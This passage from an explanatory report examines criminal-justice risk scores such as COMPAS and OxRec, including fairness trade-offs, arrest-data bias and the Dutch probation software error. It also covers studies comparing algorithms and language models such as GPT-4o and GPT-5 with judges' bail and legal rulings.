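| Labelled higher risk, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those labelled higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. White defendants who were arrested again had more often received a low score than Black defendants who were. ProPublica considered these differences unfair.

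Northpointe rejected the analysis, basing its defence on the last row. Roughly six in ten people of either race who were given the label were arrested again. If anything, the label slightly understated the risk for Black defendants. The score also ranked people equally well within each race, putting the right person first in about 62 percent of pairs.

Larson and colleagues also compared defendants of the same age and sex with similar charges, criminal records and later conduct. Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score. But COMPAS also uses facts that this comparison left out, such as education and employment, and these could explain the remaining gap. The comparison can't show whether using them was justified.

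ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. The journalists dropped people without two full years of follow-up only if they had not been arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1 percent, when it should have been 36.2. Correcting the mistake hardly changed the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who were not arrested again, because the mistake had been to include too many people who were. The correction has a larger effect on the share of people labelled higher risk who were arrested again. If the error rates stay the same, that share falls from 61 percent in ProPublica's figures to about 52 percent.

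### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe used different definitions of fairness, and a score can rarely satisfy both. To see why, let p be the share of a group of N people who reoffend. Let FNR be the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the positive predictive value.

The number of people who reoffend and carry the higher-risk label is

TP = N × p × (1 − FNR)

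These true positives make up a share PPV of everyone with the label. The rest are false positives, so their number is

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate is FP divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, N × (1 − p). Substituting the first two lines gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different reoffending rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 50 and 30 percent. The score wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend in the first group (40 percent), and 120 of the 700 in the second (about 17 percent).

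| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and labelled higher risk | 300 | 180 |
| Do not reoffend but labelled higher risk | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the score identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who would never reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be labelled high risk as those in the other group.

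The same arithmetic explains most of the gap in Broward County. If white defendants had reoffended at the same rate as Black defendants, 51 percent, with their PPV and FNR unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 38 percent. The actual false positive rates were 23 percent for white defendants and 45 percent for Black defendants, so other differences account for about 7 points of the gap.

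A better score would reduce the problem but not remove it. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rate falls to 10 percent in group A and about 4 percent in group B. Far fewer harmless people would be labelled high risk, but the rate in group A would still be 2.3 times the rate in group B. The two definitions would be compatible only if prediction were perfect or both groups reoffended at the same rate.

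A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for group A. It would then treat two people with the same forecast differently because of their group, and the label would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. Which definition of fairness should take priority depends on the purpose. Northpointe's standard suits a judge who wants to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend, while ProPublica's suits a defendant who will not reoffend and cares more about the chance of being wrongly labelled.

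Most validation studies adopt the first standard. Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three of their 11 studies reported worse prediction for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that comparing false positive rates might have given a less favourable picture.

COMPAS did not meet even Northpointe's standard when men and women were compared. Among people rated high risk in Broward County, 61.2 percent of men reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 percent of women did. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use. Leaving out a sensitive characteristic can therefore harm the group the omission is meant to protect, which is a reason for OxRec's large deduction for women.

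### Arrests are not offences

All these figures depend on arrest records. Larson and colleagues counted someone as a reoffender if they were arrested for a new crime, and the Public Safety Assessment also predicts new arrests. The police make an arrest only if they find out about an offence and act on it, so the data reflect where officers patrol and whom they stop.

Suppose courts release 1,000 people in each of two districts, and 400 in each commit another crime. The police catch half of them in the first district and a quarter in the second, so the recorded reoffending rates are 20 and 10 percent. A score built on those records will rate people like those in the first district as twice as risky, even though both groups reoffend equally often.

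Heavier policing can affect scores even when the tool doesn't use addresses. People in the heavily policed district will also accumulate longer criminal records, so anything that adds points for earlier convictions will raise their scores. The Public Safety Assessment adds points for a charge that was pending at the time of the arrest, before any court has decided whether the person was guilty. Charging practices also affect scores, because of the rule that counts violent convictions separately. A prosecutor who files three violent charges over one incident can give a defendant a worse record than a colleague who files one.

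Ordinary validation can't detect this error. If researchers test the score against new arrests in the two districts, they will find it perfectly calibrated, with 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other arrested as forecast, even though it is wrong about crime.

This also weakens Northpointe's defence. In Broward County, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with the higher-risk label were arrested again. If, to use invented figures, the police caught 90 percent of the Black reoffenders and 80 percent of the white ones, the true reoffending rates among those labelled would be 70 and 74 percent. The label would then have been harsher on Black defendants for the same level of risk. We can't tell from arrest records alone what the real catch rates were, or how much of the difference between 51 and 39 percent came from policing and how much from offending.

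Missed court dates don't depend on the police in this way, but a score that predicts them well may still be poor at predicting violence, which is often what worries a judge most. Violent reoffending is also rarer, so even a score that ranks defendants fairly well can flag many people who never commit it. ProPublica found that only 20 percent of the people COMPAS flagged for violent reoffending were charged with a violent crime within two years.

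### Lay people against COMPAS

A risk score with a modest AUC might still be useful if people predict reoffending less accurately. Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether they do by recruiting members of the public online and showing them short descriptions of defendants, with facts such as age and criminal history. The participants predicted who would reoffend about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product with 137 questions.

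However, the participants were told immediately after each prediction whether it was right. When Lin and colleagues (2020) ran similar experiments without immediate feedback, people did considerably worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that people probably did well in the first experiment because of its design.

Feedback may help partly by teaching people how common reoffending is. These experiments typically pay participants according to the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If 45 of 100 defendants reoffend and a participant forecasts 80 percent for all of them, her average Brier score is 0.37. If feedback teaches her to forecast 45 percent instead, her score improves to 0.25. Her AUC is 0.5 in both cases, because her forecasts don't distinguish the defendants who reoffend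 from those who don't.

Judges rarely get such feedback. A defendant may be rearrested many months after a bail hearing and appear before a different judge, and nobody can learn what a detained defendant would have done. The experiments also gave participants only relevant facts, in the same format each time, whereas a judge must pick them out of police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments. Both conditions probably made the participants more accurate. On the other hand, the participants were not judges, had no experience with defendants, and could not use facts about a case that the score leaves out. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how a judge would compare with COMPAS, but they do suggest that a few basic facts provide most of what COMPAS can predict.

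### A mistake in the Dutch probation service

Validation studies test a score as its designers intended it to work, but the version officials use may differ. The inspectorate's audit of OxRec found that the Dutch probation service had never used the score correctly. The country's three probation organisations applied it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and officers included the result in their reports to the courts.

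The most serious mistake was in the software. OxRec has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who have not, and the programmers had swapped them, so forecasts were too low for the first group and too high for the second. The software also used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse in forecasts of general reoffending, instead of the published 0.571. Both mistakes dated from the launch in 2018.

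Adapting the tool to a new country caused other problems. The original score included migration background and severe mental illness. The probation service wanted to avoid using ethnicity, so the software gave everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background, the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. It treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, which made the forecasts too low for people with psychosis. The definitions of 11 of the 13 remaining inputs had also changed. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, but Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. The probation service could have adjusted all the weights to these changes by retraining the model on Dutch data, but it never did.

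To estimate the effect of the faults, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each result with and without them. For general reoffending, the faults put about 21 percent of all combinations in the wrong risk category, with 14.4 percent too low and 6.7 percent too high. For violent reoffending, where the two formulas differ less, about 6 percent were in the wrong category. The simulation gave rare and common combinations equal weight, so the share of real people in the wrong category for general reoffending could be higher or lower than 21 percent.

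OxRec consistently gave two people with the same answers the same score, whichever officer entered the answers, but both scores were wrong in the same way. If officers had done the sums by hand, they would have made scattered mistakes, and a colleague might have noticed that their results differed. APPR's ban on hand calculation protects against scattered mistakes but leaves the risk of a shared one. Publishing the formula did not help the Dutch, because the mistake was in the code. The inspectorate found that there were too few software tests to catch it and no plan to check periodically whether the forecasts were still accurate.

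The audit also raised a concern about discrimination, because OxRec still used income and a score for the defendant's neighbourhood, both of which can stand in for ethnicity. The law allows such inputs only under strict conditions, including evidence that they substantially improve the forecasts. The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score, arguing that it changed the result by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. Such a small effect makes large-scale discrimination less likely, but it also undermines the case for keeping the score.

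The probation service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026. The responsible state secretary told parliament in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) that officers would meanwhile rely on their own structured assessments, with a colleague checking the advice. He expected OxRec to return after repairs because he thought it made advice more consistent. He also said it was impossible to establish whether scores from the swapped formulas had changed any officer's advice or any court's decision.

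## Whether following an algorithm would have beaten judges' past decisions

Even a flawed risk score may be better than a judge working without one. Researchers can use records of past bail hearings to work out whom an algorithm would have released, but simply counting how many of those people missed court or committed a crime wouldn't show whether the algorithm would have done better than the judges. This is because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, and because judges may have had aims other than predicting accurately.

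### Missing outcomes and other aims

Selective labels can make an algorithm look safer than it is. Suppose 50 defendants have identical records. The judge detains 10 of them because she learns at the hearing that they plan to leave the state, and releases the other 40, of whom 8 miss court. A researcher who has only the records might assume that the detained defendants would also have missed court at a rate of 20 percent, which is 2 of the 10. If 7 would have missed it, an algorithm that releases all 50 would lead to 15 missed court dates, but the researcher would predict only 10. The assumption is safe only if the judge's extra information did not help her predict who would miss court, and the comparison is partly meant to test whether it did.

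Some researchers make this assumption anyway and acknowledge it as a limitation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) did both in their study of a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that always following the tool would have meant shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending.

Risk is only one consideration at sentencing, so a judge who gives a likely reoffender a short sentence may not have misjudged the risk. Bail decisions are easier to study. New York City, for example, asks its judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court. But even there, judges can differ in how much risk they accept. If an algorithm detains more people than a judge does, fewer defendants will usually miss court, even if the algorithm predicts no better. Researchers therefore need to compare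 algorithms and judges at the same release rate.

### Comparing lenient judges with strict ones

The usual solution relies on random assignment, which gives judges in the same courthouse comparable defendants. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss court. The algorithm then picks the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 releases to detain. Because all 90 went free, the researcher can look up what those 20 did. If 10 of them missed court, then 8 of the remaining 70 did, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 70.

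| | Detained | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 30 | 70 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 30 | 70 | 8 |

The strict judge and the algorithm both release 70 people, but the algorithm's choices result in a third fewer missed court dates. Detaining 20 of the lenient judge's releases at random would have prevented about 4 of their 18 missed court dates. The strict judge's releases had 6 fewer missed court dates than the lenient judge's, so his extra detentions were only slightly better than random.

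This method can test only an algorithm that detains more people than the lenient judge did, because it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released any of the 10 people she detained. The algorithm also benefits from her decisions. If she detained several people with harmless-looking records because of something she learned in court, the algorithm's results count them as detained too. The comparison with the strict judge is therefore fair only if both judges are about equally good at using such information.

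### Bail decisions in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of this kind. The researchers used arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision on pretrial release. Their algorithm used gradient boosted trees, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They used the people lenient judges released to estimate what stricter judges' detainees would have done if released. For people whom even the most lenient judges detained, they ran the simulation under different assumptions about how much the judges had learned from unrecorded facts.

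In the simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime, which here mainly means missing court, by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people. Alternatively, it could reduce detention by up to 41.9 percent without more crime, but a court could not get both reductions in full. If 16 of every 100 released defendants missed court under the judges, about 12 would do so under the algorithm with the same number released. If judges detained 28 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm could detain about 16 and leave crime unchanged. It could make either improvement while also reducing racial disparities. The results also held when the researchers allowed for judges giving weight to a defendant's job or marriage.

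The gains are so large partly because of whom strict judges choose to detain. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the additional defendants strict judges detained came from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than being the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release. Strict judges therefore locked up many low-risk defendants while releasing some of the riskiest. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48 percent.

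Many of the judges' errors were linked to the current charge. Judges tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Sunstein has suggested that judges give the current charge too much weight because it comes to mind most easily.

The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' conduct. Following this model would have reduced crime compared with the judges' actual decisions. The model applies a judge's usual response to the recorded facts in every case and ignores everything else that affected her. If her departures from that usual response had mostly reflected useful information from the hearing, the model should have done worse than she did.

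### Which judges make mistakes

The New York comparison pools judges who may have different aims and learn different things in court. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) therefore reanalysed the same data one judge at a time. He asked whether any attitude to risk, combined with any amount of private information, could explain a judge's decisions.

Let c be the risk above which a judge prefers to detain. If she predicts accurately, everyone she releases has a risk of at most c, given all she knows, and everyone she detains has a risk of at least c. For any two groups A and B to which she applies the same c, it follows that

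failure rate among those released in A ≤ c ≤ failure rate among those detained in B

where a failure is a missed court date. Private information can't excuse a judge who breaks this rule, because "all she knows" already includes it.

The right-hand side is unobserved, but lenient judges' records give an upper limit on it. Suppose lenient judges release 96 of every 100 low-risk defendants, and 6 of those miss court. Even if all 4 detainees would also have missed court, that makes at most 10 in 100. A stricter judge with comparable defendants releases 80 of every 100, of whom 4 miss court, so at most 6 of her 20 low-risk detainees, or 30 percent, would have missed court. If 40 percent of the high-risk defendants she released missed court, c would have to be at least 40 percent and at most 30 percent, which is impossible, so she must be misjudging at least one group.

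Rambachan ran this test on the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. At least 20 percent of them made systematic mistakes, even when he allowed their thresholds to vary with the defendant's race and age. The figure was at least 32 percent when he allowed thresholds to vary with race and whether the charge was a felony. These are cautious minimums because he corrected for false alarms from testing many judges. Without that correction, about half failed. The judges who failed acted as if the riskiest and safest defendants were more alike than they were, and their largest errors all involved people in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk.

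The conclusion depends on what judges are allowed to care about. If they may set a different threshold for every combination of recorded facts, no set of decisions can prove a mistake. The test treats unrecorded facts only as clues to risk, so it may wrongly count a prediction error when a judge releases a risky mother because nobody else can look after her children. The conclusion also depends on random assignment, which Rambachan's checks supported for every group except young Black defendants. The departures for that group were small, but they are still a weakness because most of the largest errors involved Black defendants.

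Rambachan then simulated replacing judges with an algorithm. He measured results by combining missed court dates with the detention rate, assuming the worst case consistent with the missing data. Replacing the mistaken judges only for the riskiest and safest defendants never did worse than leaving the decisions to them, and improved this measure by up to 20 percent. The algorithm's AUC was about 0.69, no better than that of many scores already in use, so these gains did not require unusually accurate predictions.

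Replacing judges with the algorithm in every case had less certain effects and could make results up to 25 percent worse, depending on how much weight was given to unnecessary detention. For the judges who had failed the test, full replacement either brought no improvement or made results worse when an unnecessary detention counted 0.3 to 0.8 times as much as a missed court date. One possible reason is that these judges knew something useful about defendants in the middle of the risk range. An algorithm could correct their errors at the extremes, but that knowledge would be lost if it decided the remaining cases too.

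### When an override helps

A court can try to keep that knowledge by letting the judge override the algorithm. Whether this helps depends on which recommendations she rejects. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the judge overrides it in 30. If eight overrides correct its errors and 22 reverse recommendations that were right, the number of correct decisions falls from 80 to 66.

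| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge follows the tool | 58 correct decisions | 12 errors |
| Judge overrides the tool | 22 errors | 8 correct decisions |

The final number of correct decisions is 58 + 8 = 66, so the judge has made the results worse even though she caught 40 percent of the tool's errors. In general, if A is the number of cases the tool gets right, k the number of overrides and h the number of overrides that correct an error,

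correct decisions = A − k + 2h

Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct an error. If this judge had chosen her 30 overrides at random, about 6 would have corrected an error and accuracy would have fallen to 62. Her actual choices were better than random but still lowered accuracy. If she had overridden only 10 recommendations and corrected an error in 6 of them, accuracy would have risen to 82.

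Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the effect of overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk score. They compared each judge's misconduct rate, meaning the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, with the rate the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate. Matching the release rates keeps a judge's preference for releasing more people from affecting the comparison, so any difference reflects how well she chose whom to release.

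The algorithm would have released some people whom judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done. They took all defendants below a given score and compared judges who released different shares of them. Suppose 12 percent of those released misbehave under judges who release 80 percent of this group, and 14 percent under judges who release 90 percent. Extending that trend gives 16 percent for a judge who releases them all, as an algorithm with that cut-off would. A judge who releases the same share of all defendants as the algorithm, but has a misconduct rate of 18 percent, has done worse than the algorithm would have.

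On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10 percent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers extrapolated in other ways or counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only new violent crimes. But the study covered 62 judges, so the better group contains only about six people.

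The better judges had about as much experience as the others and similar political affiliations, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the score about as often and for defendants with similar records. The researchers therefore looked for an explanation in information the algorithm lacked. Much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done, they used the recorded facts to build a model of each group's decisions. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Departing from their usual pattern seems to have helped the better judges and hurt the weaker ones.

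Details from the case files fit this explanation. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted misconduct poorly, and too little to aggravating facts that predicted it well. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. That arrest did not help predict what the next defendant would do, and the extra detentions did not detectably change misconduct rates at a given level of release.

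In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to race and other demographic facts when deciding whether to require money bail. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. They were also more likely to order treatment or counselling and less likely to require money. Angelova and colleagues suggest that training judges to focus on the relevant facts might improve their decisions. But some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set, because treatment could make a defendant less likely to miss court or offend. If so, teaching other judges only to predict risk the same way would not produce the same results.

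### How far judges already follow formulas

If most of a judge's decisions follow from a few recorded facts, a formula might replace her with little loss. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates chose between release on a personal bond, which requires no money up front, and a secured bond, which does. For each magistrate, the researchers searched for small decision trees that reproduced these choices. Such a tree might split cases by whether the defendant is under 25, then by whether he has an earlier warrant, and so on until it reaches a decision.

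No good tree could reproduce about 18 percent of the decisions. The researchers read the records for 100 of these cases and found that all involved mistakes on forms, charges in other counties, or details missing from the database. In two family assaults that looked similar in the data, the magistrate treated the defendants differently because one attack was much more violent. After the researchers removed all the cases that no good tree could reproduce, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

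That figure overstates how predictable the magistrates were, because it was calculated after removing their unpredictable decisions. For one magistrate, the best tree matched 66 percent of decisions before the removal, and a tree fitted to the remaining cases matched 92 percent. Some of the removed cases also contained the kind of private information that the better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have used well. A formula that can't account for how violent an assault was may lose something important.

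The magistrates' formulas also differed. Age mattered for all 21, but being African American was among the 15 most important variables for only 12. The models of two magistrates gave different results for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time.

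The 55 percent figure is hard to interpret because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all the cases, and two who refused at random at that rate would agree about 71 percent of the time. The lower figure may depend on how the researchers sampled and matched the cases. Even so, the gap between 76 and 55 percent suggests that the choice of magistrate matters. If each magistrate followed a formula based on her own decisions, she would be more consistent, but the differences between magistrates would remain. The study did not examine whether defendants later missed court or offended, so it can't show whether any of these formulas would do better than the magistrate or a risk score.

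### Why simulated gains are not achieved gains

In the New York simulations, the court always follows the algorithm. Suppose a judge's decisions lead to 16 missed court dates and the algorithm's would lead to 12. If she accepts half of its proposed changes, chosen at random, the number falls to about 14. If she rejects the changes that would have helped most, the number may not fall at all. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges already had a score, and their overrides still led to more misconduct than following it would have.

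A court may also use a weaker algorithm than the one in the simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues built theirs from a large set of local cases, but many courts use simple scores designed elsewhere. Dane County's recommendations were based on such a score, and they did worse than the judge on several measures.

The simulations also hold either the release rate or the crime rate fixed while the algorithm improves the other. A real judge who sees more high scores than she expected may detain more people. The past cases reflect how police, prosecutors and courts behaved at the time. If a court starts reminding people of their hearings, the old forecasts could be too high, and prosecutors who know which charges raise a score could change the charges they file. Courts that have adopted risk scores have so far seen modest effects at most, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

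## Language models given the same cases as judges

A language model, unlike a risk score that can only make forecasts, can read the papers in a case and rule on a point of law. So researchers can give a model the same case file that judges ruled on in an earlier experiment and compare the rulings. The most detailed comparisons reuse two experiments that Holger Spamann of Harvard Law School ran with colleagues to test whether judges follow the law. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran repeated both with language models.

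### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The appeal depended on whether that offence requires "specific direction", meaning help aimed at the crimes themselves and not just at the war effort.

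The experiment used four versions of the case, varying the precedent and the defendant. Each judge received an earlier tribunal decision holding either that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported upholding the conviction, or that it was necessary, which supported reversing it. Neither precedent was binding. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later helped lead a reconciliation commission or an unrepentant Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. His attitude after the war had no bearing on the legal question.

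The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. None of the judges mentioned character in their written reasons. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) then gave the case to 91 students at elite American law schools. The students responded to the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

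Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 25 times in each version. The differences they report between the groups imply roughly these rates of upholding the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent supports | 31 judges | 91 students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
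| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 98 percent of the time when the precedent supported upholding it and 76 percent when the precedent supported reversal. The students' rate also fell, from 92 to 60 percent, but the judges' rate rose from 65 to 86 percent, against the precedent. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was a formalist, like the students. It followed precedent fairly loosely, however, because it still upheld most convictions when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suggest that it may lean towards upholding because most real appeals fail.

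Only about eight judges saw each version, so the judges' percentages are rough. The finding that precedent hardly moves judges has better support. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries. They could barely detect an effect of precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant.

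The written reasons also differed. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 percent of its explanations, compared with 61 percent for the judges. It never discussed how the ruling might affect future conduct, which 63 percent of the students did. Three judges wrote reasons for upholding the conviction but recorded a vote to reverse it, a mistake GPT-4o never made. However, 24 of GPT-4o's rulings changed when Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings.

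The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version of the case. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it. They then had it apply five legal philosophies to the version in which the sympathetic defendant faced an unfavourable precedent, and it upheld the conviction every time. Sympathy had a measurable effect only when the prompt asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. By their account, it then endorsed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often than the unsympathetic defendant's, the reverse of what the judges had done.

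Posner and Saran's explanation is that models learn from texts in which judges present their decisions as following from the law. If sympathy influences judges but never appears in their opinions, a model can't easily learn it from those opinions. GPT-4o may also simply have missed the cues for sympathy. The trial judgment was too long for it to read at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran suspect that summarising removed the cues, but the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

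Several newer models could read the whole file. Of 14 repetitions with different models and settings, 12 were closer to the students than to the judges, and both exceptions used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Meta's Llama 4 Scout did respond to sympathy, but less than to precedent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the judges by about 60 percentage points on average and from the students by 33. A model that always followed precedent would differ from them by about that much, so Gemini 3 Pro was probably much more strictly formalist than either GPT-4o or the students.

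### A car accident with two possible laws

The first experiment used a war crimes appeal, which is an unusual kind of case, and its precedents were not binding. The second, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024), recruited 61 federal judges and gave them an ordinary injury claim, with clearer instructions about which law to apply.

In one version, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in Kansas while a friend is driving. Both live in Nebraska. The friend then moves to Wyoming, and Parker sues him there. The court has valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law lets her recover all of it, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The file also portrays her as more deserving than the driver.

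Wyoming courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened, so the designated answer is Kansas law, and Parker gets $250,000. A judge who chooses Nebraska law makes an error, even if the cap seems unfair to her. Two of the three judges who received this version chose Nebraska law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 each version 25 times, and it chose Kansas law in all 25 runs of this one.

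The experiment had eight versions because it varied which party deserved sympathy, which state the accident happened in and where the plaintiff sued. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both people always lived in the other state. South Dakota, the alternative place to sue, has a looser test. Its courts use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived. If Parker had sued in South Dakota after her accident in Kansas, the designated answer would have been Nebraska law and the full $750,000.

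| | Judges who gave the designated answer | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (fixed rule) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota (flexible standard) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| Total | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

The judges' overall rate is low partly because nearly four-fifths of them received a South Dakota version. If the two states had counted equally, as they did for GPT-5, the judges' rate would have been about 61 percent.

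Sympathy for one party or the other made no significant difference to the judges or to GPT-5. The cap may have influenced the judges. They chose Nebraska law, which has no cap, in 23 of the 33 cases (70 percent) where it was the designated answer and in 19 of the 28 (68 percent) where it was not, so overall they gave the full award about equally often whatever the law required. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation, but acknowledge that the sample is too small to establish this.

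### Which of the judges' answers were wrong

In the table, judges appear to obey a fixed rule more often than a flexible standard, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the standard from a preference for the place of the accident. Wyoming's law looks to the place of the accident and South Dakota's to the parties' home state, so a judge who always favoured the place of the accident would score 100 percent in Wyoming and zero in South Dakota without paying attention to either state's law. Klerman and Spamann recognised this flaw.

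GPT-4.1 gave the designated answer in every South Dakota run and in none of the Wyoming runs. Its overall rate of 50 percent is close to the judges' 52 percent, but it apparently reached that rate by always choosing the law of the parties' home state.

Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer. Its text lists the place of injury, the place of the conduct, the parties' homes and the centre of their relationship as relevant. According to an official comment, a shared home state is "likely" to have the closest connection. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. That judge may have weighed the factors lawfully, even though the choice counts as an error in the experiment.

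Setting South Dakota aside for this reason leaves only 13 judges, three of whom gave the wrong answer. Two of those three invoked a public-policy exception to Wyoming's rule so that Parker could recover in full. GPT-5 still did better, but the judges' accuracy no longer looks close to 50%.

However, not all the South Dakota answers can be justified as discretion. The legal test is where people lived at the time of the accident. In 14 of their 26 wrong decisions, the judges treated the two as living in different states because the driver had moved afterwards. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions.

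Newer models mostly did better than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the designated answer in 92 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 90, OpenAI's o4-mini in 79, Llama 4 Maverick in 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50. Some of the weaker models also tended to avoid applying the cap. GPT-4o mentioned Nebraska's lack of a cap in a third of its wrong decisions, so at least some models seem to have acquired the same bias against the cap that may have influenced the judges.

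GPT-5 could also have achieved a perfect score from memory if Klerman and Spamann's article was in its training data. When Posner and Saran asked it to identify the source of the materials, it could not, and it sometimes confidently named Cass Sunstein. This makes simple recall unlikely but does not rule it out. GPT-5 also scored perfectly when they told it that it was taking part in an experiment, although other researchers have found that small changes in wording can alter a model's legal answers. All 200 runs came from one model, so they show how reliably GPT-5 answers this question and are not comparable to the views of 200 separate judges.

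### Sentences measured against the judges' average

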